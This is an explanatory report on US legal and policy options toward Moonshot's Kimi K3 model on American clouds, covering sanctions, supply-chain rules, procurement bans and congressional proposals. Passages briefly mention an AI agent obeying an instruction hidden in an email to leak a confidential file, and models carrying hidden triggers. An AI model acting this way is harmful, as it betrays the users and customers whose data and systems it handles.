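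Suppose a thief breaks into Amazon's servers and steals customers' prompts. Amazon controls those servers and already has to protect them, so a guarantee would add little. Suppose instead that K3, working as an agent, follows an instruction hidden in an email and sends out a confidential file. Amazon can reduce that risk, but the customer decides which mailboxes and websites the agent can reach. And if K3 writes a program with a flaw that a criminal exploits a year later, Amazon may never have seen the finished program.

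A cloud could reasonably promise to run certain checks, but it could not honestly promise that K3 contains no hidden trigger. It could not promise that about American models either, but the order would have applied only to Chinese ones, so K3 would have carried a legal risk that its American competitors did not.

If a cloud made a profit of $2 million a quarter from K3, liability for a single breach that cost a customer $50 million would exceed six years of that profit. Cloud contracts usually cap the provider's liability at roughly what the customer has paid over the past year, but the order would be pointless if it left those caps in place. The risk would also be hard to insure, because insurers have no record of past losses from which to price a hidden trigger.

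A cloud's lawyers would probably advise it to drop the model, and the order would then work as a ban. A large claim would threaten smaller hosts such as Fireworks more than Amazon, which could survive one.

A milder order could make a host liable only if it skipped specified checks and a customer was harmed as a result. There is a good case for this, because a cloud earns money from K3 and can examine it better than most customers can. A business running K3 on its own servers would apparently need no guarantee under either version, though it might do fewer checks than Amazon.

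The order would also have needed a legal basis, since a president can't normally create a new right to sue by signing an order. The most likely basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions by licence after declaring a national emergency. A licence to host K3 could require the cloud to compensate customers. But the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and a cloud could argue that it doesn't authorise compulsory guarantees either.

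### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions would be a more familiar use of the same law. Section 1702 (*Presidential authorities* in the U.S. Code) lets the president prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign national has "any interest". The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The government can also freeze property during an investigation.

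Treasury could impose sanctions without a new emergency declaration. An executive order on cyber activity, in force since 2015, already covers people who receive or use trade secrets obtained by "cyber-enabled means", according to *The Trump administration targets trade secret theft through first of its kind*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control decides whom to sanction under the order.

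Congress added a separate power in the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2023). To use it against Moonshot, the president must determine that the company knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, "significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. "Knowingly" includes cases in which the company should have known. The theft must have happened after the act took effect in January 2023. It must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to cause one.

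The act leaves these decisions to the president, who had delegated the power by November 2024. Nobody had used it by then, as Nunnenkamp, Rymland-Kelly and Cinelli (2024) pointed out in *US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Could Be Imminent*. The State Department first used it on February 24, 2026, to sanction Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had allegedly bought secret hacking tools from Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor. Treasury sanctioned the broker under the cyber order the same day.

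That case was easier than Moonshot's would be, because the tools were plainly secret. A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison for selling them. Congress borrowed its definition of a trade secret from a criminal statute, which covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Claude's answers hardly fit that definition, because Anthropic sells them to anyone who accepts its terms and lives in a permitted country, and millions of customers could have received the same answer.

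The government's best case would be based on Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's reasoning, rather than the more prominent claim about Fable. Claude's full reasoning fits the statute better because Anthropic now shows customers only a summary and tries to stop them from extracting the rest. The statute also treats reverse engineering as lawful but misrepresentation as improper, so the alleged use of fake identities would help the government.

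Steptoe expects the administration to interpret "significant threat" broadly enough to include AI. Moonshot would have little chance to object beforehand. Rice (2023) argues in *Parties Will Face Barriers Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions* that the act raises serious due-process problems because it gives companies so little opportunity to contest a decision. If Moonshot sued under the emergency law, the government could show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company.

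A finding of theft would not automatically end the payments. The act requires the president to impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions on a company. He could put Moonshot on the Entity List, ban government purchases from it, refuse visas to its officers, deny it export financing and oppose loans to it from international banks. Those five would leave the revenue share legal. He could instead block all its property or prohibit bank transfers that involve it. He could also bar Americans from buying its shares, which would hurt Moonshot because it is preparing to list in Hong Kong.

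The act is stricter with individuals. The president's report must also identify the company's chief executive and directors, and the government must then freeze their American assets and deny them visas. The president can waive any of these sanctions if he decides this is in the national interest and tells Congress why. The act expires in January 2030.

If the government blocked Moonshot, Amazon would have to stop paying it and put any money it already owed into a frozen account. Amazon could no longer send Moonshot usage reports or help its engineers, because both would be services to a blocked company. It would probably also have to stop selling K3, because the hosting contract is property in which Moonshot has an interest. The law protects companies that obey such an order in good faith, so Moonshot could not successfully sue Amazon in an American court for the withheld payments.

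Treasury could also license clouds to keep running K3 for American customers while Moonshot's share of the income accumulated in the frozen account, where Moonshot couldn't use it. Officials haven't publicly proposed this, but it would suit anyone whose main objection is to paying Moonshot.

### The supply-chain rules

Sanctions would punish Moonshot for what it allegedly did. The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules address the danger a foreign product poses to Americans, so Commerce could use them even if Moonshot had copied nothing. The rules come from a 2019 executive order, which also relies on the emergency-powers law.

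The Secretary of Commerce must establish three things, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The deal must involve a type of technology the rule covers, which includes artificial intelligence. A person under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, which includes any company headquartered in China, must have designed, developed or supplied that technology. The transaction must also pose an "undue or unacceptable risk".

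Moonshot clearly meets the first two conditions, so any dispute would be about risk. The Secretary can find a risk of sabotage, of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure, or of some other unacceptable harm to national security or Americans' safety. The rule requires officials to consider how severe and likely the harm is, how much control a foreign adversary has, and whether anything short of a ban would address the risk. Commerce would have to explain why K3 was still too dangerous on servers that Moonshot can't reach, though it would not need to find a hidden trigger in the model.

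The rule covers imports by electronic transmission, so a download counts. It defines "dealing in" a technology to include licensing and receiving it. In its explanation of the rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Federal Register, 2024), Commerce said it wanted to reach free services as well as paid ones. It refused some companies' request to exclude information in the public domain. Signing a contract early doesn't protect a cloud, because each new service or update under it counts as a new transaction.

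A normal review would take about three months or more. Other agencies get 21 days to comment on the Secretary's assessment and at least another 21 days' notice of a proposed decision. The companies then have 30 days to respond. If they do, the Secretary must seek the agreement of other departments, including State, Defense and Treasury, which have 14 days to answer. The Secretary can depart from these steps if following them would probably cause extraordinary harm to national security.

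Commerce can ultimately allow the deal, allow it with conditions or prohibit it. A company that breaks a prohibition faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. People who deliberately break a prohibition can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Commerce first banned a company's products this way in June 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against the American arm of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. That case is a better precedent for banning Moonshot's own service than for banning Amazon's copy of K3. Antivirus software can read nearly everything on a computer and needs constant updates from its maker, while K3 can run on Amazon's servers without any contact with Moonshot.

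Conditions on the hosting deal would suit K3 better. Commerce could let Moonshot see only monthly billing totals, bar its engineers from the cloud's systems and require independent tests before each new version. It can also demand contracts and other documents under oath, so it could find out what Amazon agreed to on audits and customer data, which the public can't.

| What the cloud does | If Treasury blocks Moonshot | If Commerce acts under the supply-chain rules | Under the hosting-liability order |
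|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights | Unclear, because the law may exempt them | Commerce could forbid it, subject to the same exemption | Legal, but hosting them brings liability |
| Pays the revenue share | Illegal without a licence | Illegal if Commerce bans the deal | Legal |
| Sends usage records | Illegal without a licence | Commerce could forbid it or allow only totals | Legal, but the cloud would probably answer for a leak |
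| Exchanges engineering help | Illegal without a licence | Commerce could forbid it or set conditions | Legal, but the cloud would probably answer for resulting faults |

### Are K3's weights "informational materials"?

The president may not use the emergency-powers law to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, such as publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. The exemption applies to any format and to both commercial and free exchanges.

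The supply-chain rules rest on this law, so they have the same limit. The trade-secret act also directs the president to use the law to block property. *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a reference page on Treasury sanctions, explains that many sanctions statutes borrow the law's powers, so how courts read the law largely determines how far those statutes reach.

A company that had downloaded K3 could argue that the weights are a published file of information, much like the contents of a CD-ROM, and so fall under the exemption for informational materials. In 2020, federal courts in Washington, D.C., and Pennsylvania stopped the first Trump administration from restricting the video app TikTok, partly because it carries such materials.

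The government would reply that people read books and watch films, whereas K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers that work as part of a machine and would teach a reader nothing. It would add that if every digital file counted as informational material, the president could hardly use the law against foreign software, and much of the supply-chain programme would be unlawful. Both sides have reasonable arguments, and the courts do not seem to have decided the question for model weights.

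Moonshot could argue that the exemption also covers payments it receives, since Americans can pay for foreign novels and a revenue share resembles an author's royalty. But a hosting deal involves more than supplying a finished work, as Moonshot and the cloud may exchange usage records, fix faults together and agree on later versions. Treasury's regulations for older programmes, such as the sanctions on Iran, limit the exemption to existing works and exclude help in creating or marketing new ones. On that reading, the exemption might cover a download of K3 but not most of the continuing relationship.

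### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive foreign ideas as well as to express their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the Post Office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech. A model's weights are less readable than source code, but researchers publish and study them, and users rely on models to write and find information. A law against possessing or sharing K3 would therefore be open to a serious First Amendment challenge.

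The government could cite a more recent TikTok case, from January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law barring app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted that China might collect data on Americans through the app. That argument would be much weaker against K3 on Amazon's servers, because the text need not go to China. Congress also hasn't passed a law specifically about K3, as it did for TikTok.

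The legality of a restriction would depend heavily on the government's stated reason. If officials banned K3 because it repeats Beijing's views on Taiwan, they would be suppressing speech for its content, which courts rarely allow. They would have a stronger case if they restricted payments because of fraud, or limited Moonshot's access to customers' data. A company can still read, study and discuss K3 without paying Moonshot a 30 percent share.

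### Should security laws protect a company's intellectual property?

Some critics accept that the government has these powers but think it would be wrong to use them for Anthropic's benefit. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls using national security authorities to enforce a company's intellectual property rights "a clear abuse". It says Anthropic should go to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block infringing imports.

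That remedy may not work for K3. The commission has power over imported "articles", and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that these are physical things, not data sent over the internet. It could perhaps stop a shipment of hard drives with K3 on them, but not a download. Anthropic could sue Moonshot for breach of contract or trade-secret theft, though it might struggle to collect damages in China.

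Using security powers this way would let officials settle a commercial dispute without a trial, as the article says. But Congress authorised sanctions in the trade-secret act against foreign companies that an American court can't easily reach. The government has published no evidence of the theft it alleges, which is the harder problem.

### Recalling the weights and regulating the contract

Washington can't recall K3. Tom's Hardware explains that copies of open models spread to public download sites and file-sharing networks, and that a company can run its copy in a data centre with no internet connection. Regulators might never know the company was using it. Companies also retrain these models on their own data, which makes it hard to say when a Chinese model has become an American one. Composer 2, which Cursor built with help from Kimi, would be a difficult case for anyone drafting a ban.

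Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hosting by the large clouds is an obvious one. Only three companies are involved, and they list their models publicly, employ large compliance departments and don't want to lose government contracts. Officials could check Amazon's catalogue and demand its payment records without searching any servers. K3's size also makes hosting a useful chokepoint, because few businesses can run the model themselves.

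How much this would achieve depends on the aim. If officials want to deny Moonshot revenue, the contracts with clouds and other hosts are the right target, because a company that runs the weights for itself apparently pays Moonshot nothing. If they want to keep insecure code out of American businesses, banning the three clouds from hosting the model would do less. Some customers would switch to American models, but others would move to smaller or foreign hosts, which may be less careful than Amazon. The ban would do very little to stop hackers, who can rent machines elsewhere.

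### What the administration has done since August

In August, the White House completed a framework under which AI developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The White House does not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework explicitly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. K3's weights had been public since July, so the framework did not restrict them.

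Even so, the administration had not necessarily decided to accept K3. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He said officials were still negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, thought the framework might unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies, because it asks for reviews of closed American models but not open ones.

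The separate negotiations had not produced a restriction on hosting by early December. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) wrote in mid-October that the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Neither Treasury nor State has announced sanctions on Moonshot, and Commerce has not announced a supply-chain decision about a Chinese model. Commerce might be reviewing such a model privately, because its rules don't require it to publish anything before a final ban.

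The latest proposal is much milder. On November 18, Reuters reported that Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The report, republished as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), cites three people who said the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. The requirement would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* also names DoorDash, which uses an earlier Kimi model.

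It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Amazon could keep selling K3 and paying Moonshot under such a rule, but it might lose customers who didn't want others to know they used a Chinese model.

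## Who is already barred from using Chinese AI, and what does Congress want to add?

Private American companies may use Kimi K3. As of early December 2026, the bans on Chinese AI apply to governments and their contractors, and the main federal bans name only DeepSeek. Texas bars its state employees from using Moonshot's products. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed keeping all Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Clouds would lose some possible K3 customers under that proposal, but nothing in the published accounts of it would stop them from selling K3 to an insurer or a retailer.

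### The Pentagon's ban

The National Defense Authorization Act is Congress's annual defence policy law. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* defines the term as anything developed by DeepSeek, by its parent company High Flyer, or by a firm that High Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20 percent of. Moonshot is a rival of DeepSeek with different backers.

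A weaker provision for other developers required the Secretary to "consider" excluding AI developed by companies that he decides are a risk to national security, if they are based in China or another adversary country or appear on certain government lists. Moonshot meets the location condition because it is based in Beijing, but the act doesn't ban K3 unless the Secretary decides that Moonshot is a risk and issues guidance excluding the model.

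Some summaries conflate the two provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a general ban on AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which is broader than the Act's text. A defence contractor that read only the summary would think K3 was already forbidden. Many contractors probably avoid all Chinese models anyway, because checking whether one is allowed is more trouble than using another model.

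Contractors may not use DeepSeek's models "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department, and the ban would extend to K3 if the Secretary issued guidance on it. An aircraft maker could therefore use DeepSeek to summarise airline passengers' complaints, but not to write software for a fighter jet. The Secretary can waive the ban for research, security testing, counterterrorism and similar operations, and mission-critical functions.

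Another section of the act, 6604, requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1. That section doesn't mention Moonshot either.

### Civilian agencies and the states

Federal agencies have mostly acted one at a time. In early 2025, the Navy, NASA and parts of the Commerce Department told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices. Apparently no law bars the whole government from buying Chinese models, since the House chairmen were still asking for one in November 2026.

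The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, proposed a far broader restriction in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, would have prohibited contractors from using foreign AI systems in GSA work, including components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". This would have ruled out K3, even on an Amazon server in Virginia, as well as French and Canadian models. Contractors objected, partly because the clause also covered open-source data and research. On June 17, GSA published a revised draft that focuses on protecting government data in large language models, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

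In January 2026, Texas added Moonshot to its list of prohibited technologies, along with Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and other Chinese companies, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List*. The list applies to state agencies and employees, not private consumers. The Texas transportation department's version, *Prohibited Technologies List*, bars all products from the listed developers and their subsidiaries and affiliates. A Texas state engineer therefore almost certainly can't use K3 for work, even through Bedrock. New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025.

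| Rule | Who has to follow it | Does it cover Moonshot? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act, section 1532 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Only if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance |
| Defence authorisation act, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | No, only DeepSeek |
| GSA's March 2026 draft | Contractors in their work for GSA | Yes, with all foreign AI, but GSA revised the draft in June |
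| Texas list | State agencies and employees | Yes, by name |

None of these rules stops a private business from using K3 for private work. The proposal in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* is based on the assumption that such use is legal, since a company can only disclose a legal use.

### What the bans mean for a cloud that sells to government

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a contract, signed in 2022 and worth up to $9 billion, to sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Section 1532 lets them sell Chinese models to other customers as long as they don't use a banned model in their Pentagon work. Amazon has offered DeepSeek's models on Bedrock since 2025, and it added another DeepSeek model in February 2026, less than two months after Congress passed the ban. A ban on K3 written the same way would probably not make Amazon drop the model.

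A cloud provider can comply by leaving the banned models out of the separate data centres it runs for government customers. Compliance is harder when a defence contractor uses the ordinary commercial service, because the provider doesn't know which prompts belong to a Pentagon contract. The law makes the contractor responsible for complying in that case, and the contractor's administrators can block particular models for their staff.

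In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), the law firm Freshfields expects the government to make contractors, subcontractors and suppliers certify that they comply before they win work. A false certificate could violate the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss. A subcontractor might not know that a tool it used contained a Chinese model. If the Secretary excluded Moonshot's AI, for example, it is unclear whether programmers on a defence project could still use Cursor's Composer 2, which an American company made by further training a Kimi model.

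Congress has written a much harsher ban before, in section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which was aimed at the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Freshfields points to it as the pattern for these rules. One part stops agencies from buying the companies' equipment. Another stops them from contracting with any company that relies on the equipment, even if only in its private business. If Congress applied that second part to AI, Amazon could not host K3 for anyone without putting its government contracts at risk, and it would surely drop the model. For the clouds, the wording of a future purchasing ban therefore matters more than whether it names Moonshot.

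### The House investigation

On April 29, 2026, House Homeland Security Committee chair Andrew Garbarino and Select Committee on the CCP chair John Moolenaar opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. They opened it with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes the chairmen's letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. They chose Anysphere because it had reportedly built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model and Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation. They argued that models copied this way can lose the safeguards of the originals and then reach terrorists or hostile states. They wrote to Airbnb because it had said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen, which it called "fast and cheap".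 They said firms like Airbnb were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

That is a strong claim about a model that answers questions about holiday rentals. Moolenaar went further in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), saying the two companies' decisions threatened critical infrastructure. Airbnb isn't critical infrastructure in any ordinary sense. Cursor is a more plausible concern, because programmers at a power company or a bank might use it.

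The chairmen were more measured by late July, when they wrote to DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes them as accepting that companies choose Chinese models for good practical reasons, including price, customisation and less dependence on a few American suppliers. They wanted safeguards "in sensitive and high-risk applications" and better American alternatives. The committees had spent three months talking to Airbnb and Anysphere by then, and may have learned something from them. A calmer political mood does not explain the change in tone, because Kratsios had just accused Moonshot of copying Fable.

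### What the three companies were doing

The committees released *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a classified annex, on November 20. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the report's account of the three companies, which draws on documents, briefings and written answers.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, so Alibaba has no need to see customers' names, addresses or complaints. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

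Anysphere sold Composer 2 as its own model without disclosing that it was built on Kimi. The public learned this only when an independent developer worked it out, so a customer with a policy against Chinese models could have broken that policy without knowing.

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. That is a small amount for a company of DoorDash's size, so some of these uses may have been minor. DoorDash said it might need up to six months to replace a model built into a larger system, but could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

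According to the report, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. In the roughly 20 pages that Bot Mutiny read, the committees don't accuse any of the three companies of breaking a law.

Amazon, the largest American cloud provider, very probably pays Moonshot for K3. This gives it a closer relationship with a Chinese developer than the companies the committees chose to investigate had.

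### The five findings

The committees reached five main findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but the use is hard to track because a company can download a model without dealing with its developer. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year.
2. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. In the ranking the committees used, the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese models.
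3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. American firms also sell Chinese labs about $500 million worth of training data a year, according to a Forbes report that the committees cite without confirming.
4. China releases open models deliberately, with state money behind them, to make other countries dependent, and its developers have now begun to charge.
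5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave. The evidence here includes the tests of insecure code and of Zhipu's hacking abilities.

The first two findings are well supported, though download counts are a poor guide to use, because developers may discard models they download and Amazon can serve thousands of customers from a single download. Other figures also support the findings. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, reported that the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, were all Chinese.

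The fourth finding is the most relevant to K3. The House Homeland Security Committee report says in its foreword that new licences "require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements". It doesn't name Moonshot there, but K3's licence contains such a clause. The chairmen see the change as part of a plan, citing a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

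Those documents are decent evidence of what Beijing wants but weaker evidence of why Moonshot changed its licence, because a company preparing to list its shares has an obvious reason to charge large resellers. Both explanations may be right. The plan also has a weakness as a way to create dependence, because Moonshot can't take back weights it has published. According to the report, Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. That would hurt customers waiting for the next Kimi, but those using K3 could keep using it.

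### Is K3 another Huawei?

The chairmen open their report by comparing Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a direct threat to American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen say something similar happened with DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Police departments, farmers and power companies had already adopted its products by the time the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

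K3 is cheap for what it can do, so a business with no particular interest in China would choose it for the same reasons a rural carrier chose Huawei. The savings go to the buyer, but the whole country shares any national risk. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to pay less up front.

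Models are also harder to trace than network equipment. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a mast and read the label, so the chairmen are right that replacing hardware at least begins with knowing where it is. But a company can download a model, retrain it, rename it and build it into a product it sells to others, as Anysphere did.

The comparison fails because the two risks work differently. A carrier's equipment handles its customers' traffic directly, and the manufacturer usually supplies updates, and often maintenance, for years, which gives it repeated chances to interfere. Moonshot has no such connection to Amazon's copy of K3 unless the contract creates one. It could have planted a hidden trigger only before publishing the model, and to add one now it would have to persuade Amazon to install a new version.

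Replacing K3 is also much cheaper than replacing network equipment because it requires no work on cell towers. For many uses, a programmer changes the model's name in the software, tests the results and adjusts some prompts, which is why DoorDash could move most of its uses almost at once. Companies that use AI have to get used to changing models regardless of US policy. Moonshot replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro after about three months, while carriers keep network equipment for many years. Spending six months to replace K3 in a deeply embedded system is a real burden, but it is closer to an ordinary software project than to rebuilding a rural phone network.

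A hosting contract makes K3 somewhat more like Huawei, because it can involve continuing payments to the supplier, as well as engineering help and new versions from it. The contract also makes K3 easier to remove, since every Bedrock customer would lose the model on the same day if Amazon dropped it.

### What the chairmen recommend

The report makes 12 recommendations in five groups. According to both Smalley and Bot Mutiny, the main ones are an American open-weight AI initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials", restrictions on Chinese-developed models in government work and infrastructure, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairmen also asked President Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. Reuters listed Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron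 and Thinking Machines' Inkling among the existing American models.

Several recommendations would affect cloud providers, but neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny describes one that would bar them from hosting a Chinese model or paying its developer.

The ban on government use would cover federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. It would apply section 1532's restrictions on DeepSeek to K3, and would cover civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. A cloud provider would have to keep K3 out of its government services, but could still sell it to other customers if Congress limited the ban to contract work.

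The proposed ban on using Chinese AI for high-risk infrastructure functions would first affect operators of power grids, water systems and similar services. A utility might have to stop using K3 to help control a substation but could perhaps still use it to draft letters to customers. A cloud provider can't tell those uses apart without looking at its customers' work, so Congress would do better to make the utility responsible for complying. A cautious provider might still refuse to offer K3 to any infrastructure company.

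An AI bill of materials would list the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned from such a list that the product used Kimi. Clouds could easily comply for models they sell under the developer's name, as Amazon does with K3, but would find it harder to trace the origins of models that other companies have retrained and uploaded. If the rule became compulsory, it would help customers more than a notice on a website, because they would learn which product contains the model.

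Clouds could adopt testing standards for AI models without a new law. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* proposes that the Commerce Department's standards agency, which houses CAISI, publish tests and risk limits for all models, including American ones. The agency can't make its standards binding, but clouds and large customers might adopt them voluntarily, and federal buyers could then write them into contracts. One of the agency's guides to protecting government information became compulsory for defence contractors that way. The article says no Chinese model so far would come close to passing. That claim is hard to judge because no one has set the limits yet, and CAISI's results have varied a lot between Chinese models.

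### The bills in Congress

The main bill on copying is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced by Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. It would punish foreign entities, mainly in China, that extract abilities from American models through what its sponsors call industrial-scale fraud, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Lawmakers might want penalties partly because, according to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI said the copying continued and changed form when it tried to block it.

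If the bill treats fraudulent extraction as an offence in itself, officials could act against Moonshot without showing that Claude's answers were trade secrets. The effect on a hosting deal would depend on whether the penalty stopped Amazon's payments, as blocking sanctions would. PixelMind AI described the House as "advancing" the bill, but the bill had probably not become law by November, when the chairmen's report still included recommendations headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

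The broadest purchasing bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI developed by companies in China and other adversary countries, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. It would cover Moonshot without naming it. The chairmen's November recommendation goes further by including critical infrastructure.

Congress is also considering a milder approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on September 6 that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was moving forward. Like the administration's disclosure plan, the bill is meant to influence companies' choices without forbidding anything.

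The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that have not passed by then.

### Where Democrats stand

Democrats have supported limits on what the government buys. The Select Committee's bipartisan 2025 report on DeepSeek suggested banning federal agencies and contractors from procuring Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act with Moolenaar. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored the Senate version with Republican Rick Scott. Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, wrote the Cloud Security Act with Moolenaar.

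This suggests that a purchasing ban could get votes from both parties. It is weaker evidence of bipartisan support for a ban on private hosting, which none of these measures would impose. The November report is by the two Republican chairmen, so it doesn't show that their committees' Democrats agree with its recommendations.

### Has anyone in Congress confronted the three clouds?

It is not clear that any lawmaker has publicly challenged Microsoft, Amazon or Google about K3 since Reuters disclosed the talks on August 26. Much of what Congress has said about Chinese models came earlier, including the letters to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash and a July letter from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, to the Commerce Secretary.

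The September bill and the November report came after the talks, but neither was clearly a response to them. The committees had begun their investigation in April, before K3 existed, and Reuters' account of the chairmen's appeal to Trump doesn't mention the three clouds. The committees came closest to addressing the talks in the foreword's sentence about licences that require large users to negotiate.

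The committees could ask the cloud companies for information that isn't public. They obtained internal records from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and could similarly ask Amazon about its agreement with Moonshot.

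## How do relations with Beijing affect the decision?

The Trump administration has a diplomatic reason not to act on its threat against Moonshot. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and the AI terms their governments announced don't mention Moonshot, Chinese models or company blacklists. Any link between those talks and Moonshot's treatment is an inference. Beijing could also disrupt a hosting deal directly, since it is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's best models.

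### The listings that Commerce never published

After the interagency committee approves an Entity List designation, the Commerce Department still has to publish it. The restrictions don't apply until then, so the department can stop a listing by not publishing it.

In 2025, the committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list, but the administration had still not listed them in June 2026, Stan reported. One of Reuters' sources, cited in Malay Mail (2026), said that at least 75 of the Chinese companies approved for listing made advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. According to StratNews Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had been reluctant since late 2025 to expand the list because he didn't want to worsen tensions with China.

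A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, a more serious accusation than copying a model. A year later the company was still not on the list, so a public accusation from a senior official does not reliably predict a listing.

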